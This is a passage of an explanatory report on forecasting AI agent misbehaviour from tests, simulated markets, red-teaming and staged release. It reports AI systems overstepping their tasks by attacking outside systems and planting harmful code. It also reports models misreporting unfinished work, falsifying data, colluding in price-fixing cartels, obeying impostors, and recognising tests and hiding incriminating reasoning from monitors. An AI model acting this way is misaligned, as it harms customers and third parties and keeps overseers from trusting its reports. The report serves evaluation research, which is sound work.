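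OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to draw out the behaviour, so the 52% doesn't predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. It is also hard to generalize from the zero, because the board can't reply to the agent. An agent that ignores a fixed request might give in to another agent that answers its objections. OpenAI adds that none of its measurements cover messages between agents that work for the same user in the same software, although it had noticed such messages in internal testing.

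Two other tests of Astra show how much its behavior can depend on the setting. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the planted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave Astra hard hacking exercises, in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, including slipping harmful code into an outside open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions in 2 of 500. Anyone who had concluded from OpenAI's test that Astra leaves systems outside its task alone would have predicted AISI's result badly.

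### Simulated markets

In Melting Pot and Concordia, designers decided beforehand how the counterparties would behave. Vending-Bench Arena instead has several models run competing vending machines at the same location, so each model's counterparties are also trying to win. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent test that the Arena grew out of. In that test, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is an average over five runs.

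Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In a later round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

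Rates are harder to estimate from the Arena. A simulated year contains many decisions, but they share one history, so each run is a single observation for a question such as whether a cartel forms. If no cartel formed in five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. If one formed in three of the five, the rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Results for one model are also a weak guide to how the next will behave. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, which built the test, describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in the earlier models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' behaviour, so a forecast that treated Opus 4.8 as the start of a trend would have been wrong.

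Simulations made up of many small deals can yield more reliable rates. In November 2025, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. Their experiments had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers specified what each customer wanted and what each business offered, so they could calculate the best possible outcome and measure how far the agents fell short of it. Good models came close when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

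This bias appeared in every model, so it looks like a disposition that could carry over to the parts market. The size of the loss it caused probably would not carry over, because the simulated businesses did not learn from one deal to the next. A real seller who discovered that speed wins would answer at once and stop improving its offers.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

A live laboratory adds people who can think of things the designers didn't. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on isolated virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory, and they could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own standing instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, encouraged by the organisers to try to break the agents by impersonation,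 persuasion or any other means.

The result is eleven case studies of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices on to one another. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. One agent that was supposed to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

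Shapira and colleagues say that a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, which is right for their purpose. They describe eleven cases in which agents failed and five in which agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email. These counts shouldn't be read as a 69% failure rate, because the researchers chose what to try, kept trying, and picked representative cases to write up.

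Estimating how often an agent will obey an impostor would also require knowing how often impostors write to it and how often it obeys them. Suppose one message in 1,000 on the market is an impersonation attempt, and the agent obeys 20% of these. It will then obey an impostor about once in 5,000 messages. A laboratory could measure the 20% with a fixed list of attacks and a fixed number of tries. The frequency of attempts depends on who writes to the agent after release, so only records from real use can supply it.

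The agents were also less autonomous than the set-up suggests. The feature meant to let them act on a schedule often failed, the team upgraded the software halfway through, and people started most of the actions. Agents with a working schedule might cause more problems, or different ones. But the failures that occurred required only a stranger with a chat account, so they could also happen in a similar deployment.

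### Real goods and real customers

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, and each agent had a budget of $100. The agents then bargained on the company's chat system for a week without consulting anybody. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

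Anthropic also ran the market three more times in parallel, with the same people and belongings, and did not reveal which run was real until the end. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in those runs, a consistent difference between the groups is good evidence that the models differ.

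People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they paid, on whether their goods sold, or on their selling prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Testers should therefore check whether a tougher prompt gets a better deal rather than assume it does.

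The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. Anyone who monitors a release by waiting for complaints will therefore miss losses that customers can't see.

These effects were measured, but in an unusually friendly market. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The market closed after a week, so no seller had time to learn which buyers were easy to exploit. Anthropic also sells both models and has a commercial interest in finding that the more expensive one is worth its price, though the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss on that ground.

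Field trials can also involve people who have not volunteered for an experiment with their colleagues. Andon Labs has put models in charge of physical vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, and describes monitoring for misbehaviour such as scamming customers. If 500 independent customers had dealt with an agent and it had cheated none of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on its rate of cheating. Customers of seven machines are not really independent, since one bad pricing decision would affect everyone using that machine.

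### Tests in which the counterparties adapt

Trivedi and colleagues call for dynamic evaluation, which tests an agent with counterparties that adapt to it. The situations in such a test come from D_π, a distribution that depends on the agent under test, rather than from a fixed distribution D. The bargaining agent illustrates what testers must settle before such a test can be informative.

They need an update rule, which states how counterparties change in response to what they experience. The agent pushes with strength x and saves $10x unless the seller walks away. Suppose it negotiates with each seller once a month, no seller walks away at first, and each month the share who walk away, w, moves a fifth of the way towards x:

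wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + 0.2 (x − wₜ).

After six months, an agent at full strength has saved an average of $36.89 per seller, and one at half strength has saved $24.22. After two years, the totals are $49.76 and $72.44. Full strength stays ahead for 14 months, so a firm that ran a one-year test would choose the wrong agent. If sellers moved half the way each month instead of a fifth, half strength would take the lead in the sixth month. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the test and on how fast sellers adapt, and testers can learn that speed only from real sellers.

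Testers also have to choose how many steps ahead the parties reason about one another. If the seller, who can ship sound or faulty parts, normally ships sound ones, an agent that expects this accepts deliveries without inspecting them. A seller that expects the agent to do so ships faulty parts, an agent that expects that inspects them, and a seller that thinks one step further goes back to sound parts. As testers add steps, the forecast switches between no faulty parts and all faulty parts. People in laboratory games usually think only one or two steps ahead, but sellers that run on language models may differ, so reporting results for several depths would be safer than picking one.

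Testers also have to decide when to stop a simulation. If the parties settle into an equilibrium, testers can report that result. If there are several equilibria, they can start many runs from different points and report how often each one occurs. Trivedi and colleagues warn that an equilibrium can keep changing, and think the process by which a society selects and reselects one matters more. That is a fair point about societies, but a firm still needs a number, and a result for each simulated month would be more useful to it than a single final score.

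The hardest requirement is comparable scores, because two agents no longer face the same sellers once the sellers have adapted. Giving both agents the same adapted sellers to make the comparison fair repeats the original mistake. The table shows the average saving in the first month with each group.

| | Sellers who adapted to full strength | Sellers who adapted to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at full strength | $0 | $5.00 |
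| Agent at half strength | $0 | $2.50 |

Full strength is never worse than half strength against the same sellers. But each agent changes the sellers it faces, and against the resulting sellers, full strength saves nothing while half strength saves $2.50. A fair comparison therefore keeps the starting population, the update rule and the duration the same, and lets the sellers diverge.

None of the trials above does all of this. The models in Vending-Bench Arena respond to one another, but the testers wrote no rules for how they respond. If a newer model replaces one competitor, the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

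### Agents that notice the test

Every method short of release has another weakness, which is that the agent may recognise it. Suppose that an agent makes false claims in 1% of negotiations when it thinks it is in a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the test negotiations, the testers will measure a rate of

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.

If it mistakes only one real negotiation in a hundred for a test, its rate on the market will be 4.96%.

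Current models can tell most tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and had it label each one as a test or real traffic. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and mislabelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. In its explanations, it mostly cited obvious cues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 is less likely to consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks. In tests for misaligned behaviour, it explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

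The latest rates of test awareness are higher. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra for three days before its release. Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the same high setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and there was so little time to examine it, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A simple bound supports this. If half the runs tell us nothing about how the agent would have acted unobserved, it might have misbehaved in all of them, which would add 50 percentage points to the misbehaviour seen in the other half, measured as a share of all runs.

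Awareness of tests can also make results overstate the danger. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacks outside systems only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate the danger. But AISI also points to real incidents in which models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then attacked real targets, so an agent's suspicion that it is being tested can itself make it dangerous.

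Testers could correct for this by dropping the runs in which the agent noticed it was being tested. This works if the agent notices at random, but it probably notices in some situations more than others. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 test runs contain a strong temptation to lie, and that an unsuspecting agent lies in 10% of those and never in the rest, for a true rate of 5%. If the agent recognizes 400 of the tempting runs as tests and never lies in them, the testers see 10 lies in 1,000 runs, or 1%. Dropping those 400 runs leaves 10 lies in 600, or 1.7%. To get the right answer, the testers would have to calculate a rate for each kind of situation and weight the rates by the original mix. Even that fails if the agent notices every tempting run.

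OpenAI made the simpler correction when it simulated Astra's use inside the company. It took 54,218 past coding tasks by employees and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final turn of each, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Monitors flagged serious misaligned actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a 53% reduction. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being in a test, the reduction was about 57%. Test awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, as long as the models mention it when they recognize a test. That assumption is becoming less reliable, because OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

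Another approach is to remove the cues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, and the rates of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures. Tools are harder to imitate. In their work on coding agents, a judge comparing a real transcript with a crudely simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

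Astra seems to have been better at detecting the simulation. Its reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from a mixture of models, OpenAI puts more weight on its realism check, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may miss flaws that a more capable model would notice.

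### Forecast rates and observed rates

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best available check on whether any of these methods work, because the same behaviours were counted after release. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast from simulation | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
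| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presents as true what its reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Does sums with the browser while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate more than tripled between models, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. In the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation's prediction.

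Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the overall comparison is fragile. The forecasts they filed before the release did slightly worse on average than assuming no change, while those they revised after the release did slightly better. They then found that they had miscopied one of the previous model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. With the correct figure, the simulation again did slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant.

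Simulation had a clearer advantage over the tests that developers traditionally report, which use conversations selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the traditional tests 7, about as many as random guessing would. The simulation's one error was predicting that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000.

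A simulation can also reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. The browser trick first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running an automated audit on a simulated release of that model. This is only one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe harms.

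Outsiders, such as a regulator without access to a company's records, can make weaker forecasts of the same sort. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better a modest 63.9% of the time.

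For the typical category, the rate being forecast varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. A developer who compares a forecast with a single week's rate could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

These results may not extend far to agents that interact with other agents. The study left out business accounts, coding agents and traffic from other companies' software, where agents that negotiate are likely to be found. In preliminary work, Williams and colleagues simulated more than one reply and saw no meaningful improvement, which suggests that ChatGPT users seldom change course in ways that affect these rates. OpenAI has since published similar estimates for GPT-5.5, adding to the record of forecasts, but a comparable record for negotiations would require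 a developer to forecast what happens after the other side has had time to learn.

### Release in stages

Every method leaves something out, so the usual advice is to combine them. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend staged testing, in which an organisation starts with simulations and gradually increases the exposure to possible harm. They also recommend checking whether different methods, such as simulations, records of past use and deliberate attacks, give results that agree, and they accept that testing before deployment has fundamental limits.

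Agreement between test methods is weaker evidence if the methods share a flaw. Two simulations populated by similar language models may both miss a trick that any experienced human seller would try, and an agent that recognises both as tests will behave well in both. A firm would therefore learn more from adding a small trial with real sellers than from adding a third simulation.

Starting with a small release is clearly worthwhile when harms occur independently. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one negotiation in 10,000. If the firm releases it straight into a million negotiations, it should expect 100 harmful cases. If it starts with 10,000 negotiations, it should expect one case and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. A second stage of 100,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem, with about ten more cases. This assumes that somebody recognises the harm when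 it happens, and the contentment of Haiku users in Project Deal is some reason to doubt that.

Engineers often allow for remaining error with a safety factor, such as designing a bridge to carry several times its expected load. A developer could do the same by multiplying each forecast rate by a fixed number and releasing the agent only if the result is still acceptable. For GPT-5.4, doubling the forecasts would have covered the observed rate in 15 of the 20 categories, and multiplying them by four would have covered 19. Covering the browser trick would have required a factor of about 21. That factor would have raised the forecast for misstated tool results to over 4% of replies, when the true rate was 0.2%, and few models would pass such a test.

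Dividing by four might be a sensible starting point for chatbots, though that factor fits these forecasts partly because it was derived from them. It would not protect the firm with the bargaining agent. Tests predict that the agent will save $10 at full strength, so the firm would still expect $2.50 after dividing by four, but the agent saves nothing. A safety factor covers errors of a familiar size, and there is no reason to expect the effect of adaptation to stay within that range.

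Staged release has a similar gap. Reid and colleagues limit their advice to organisations that control all the agents involved, and exclude open markets. On the parts market, sellers may keep their tactics while the agent handles 1% or even 10% of trade, then all change them at 30%. The early stages would then reveal no problem. The firm can partly avoid this by using the agent for every purchase in one small region. Local sellers then have as much reason to respond as they would after a full release, and the damage stays in that region as long as they don't also sell elsewhere.
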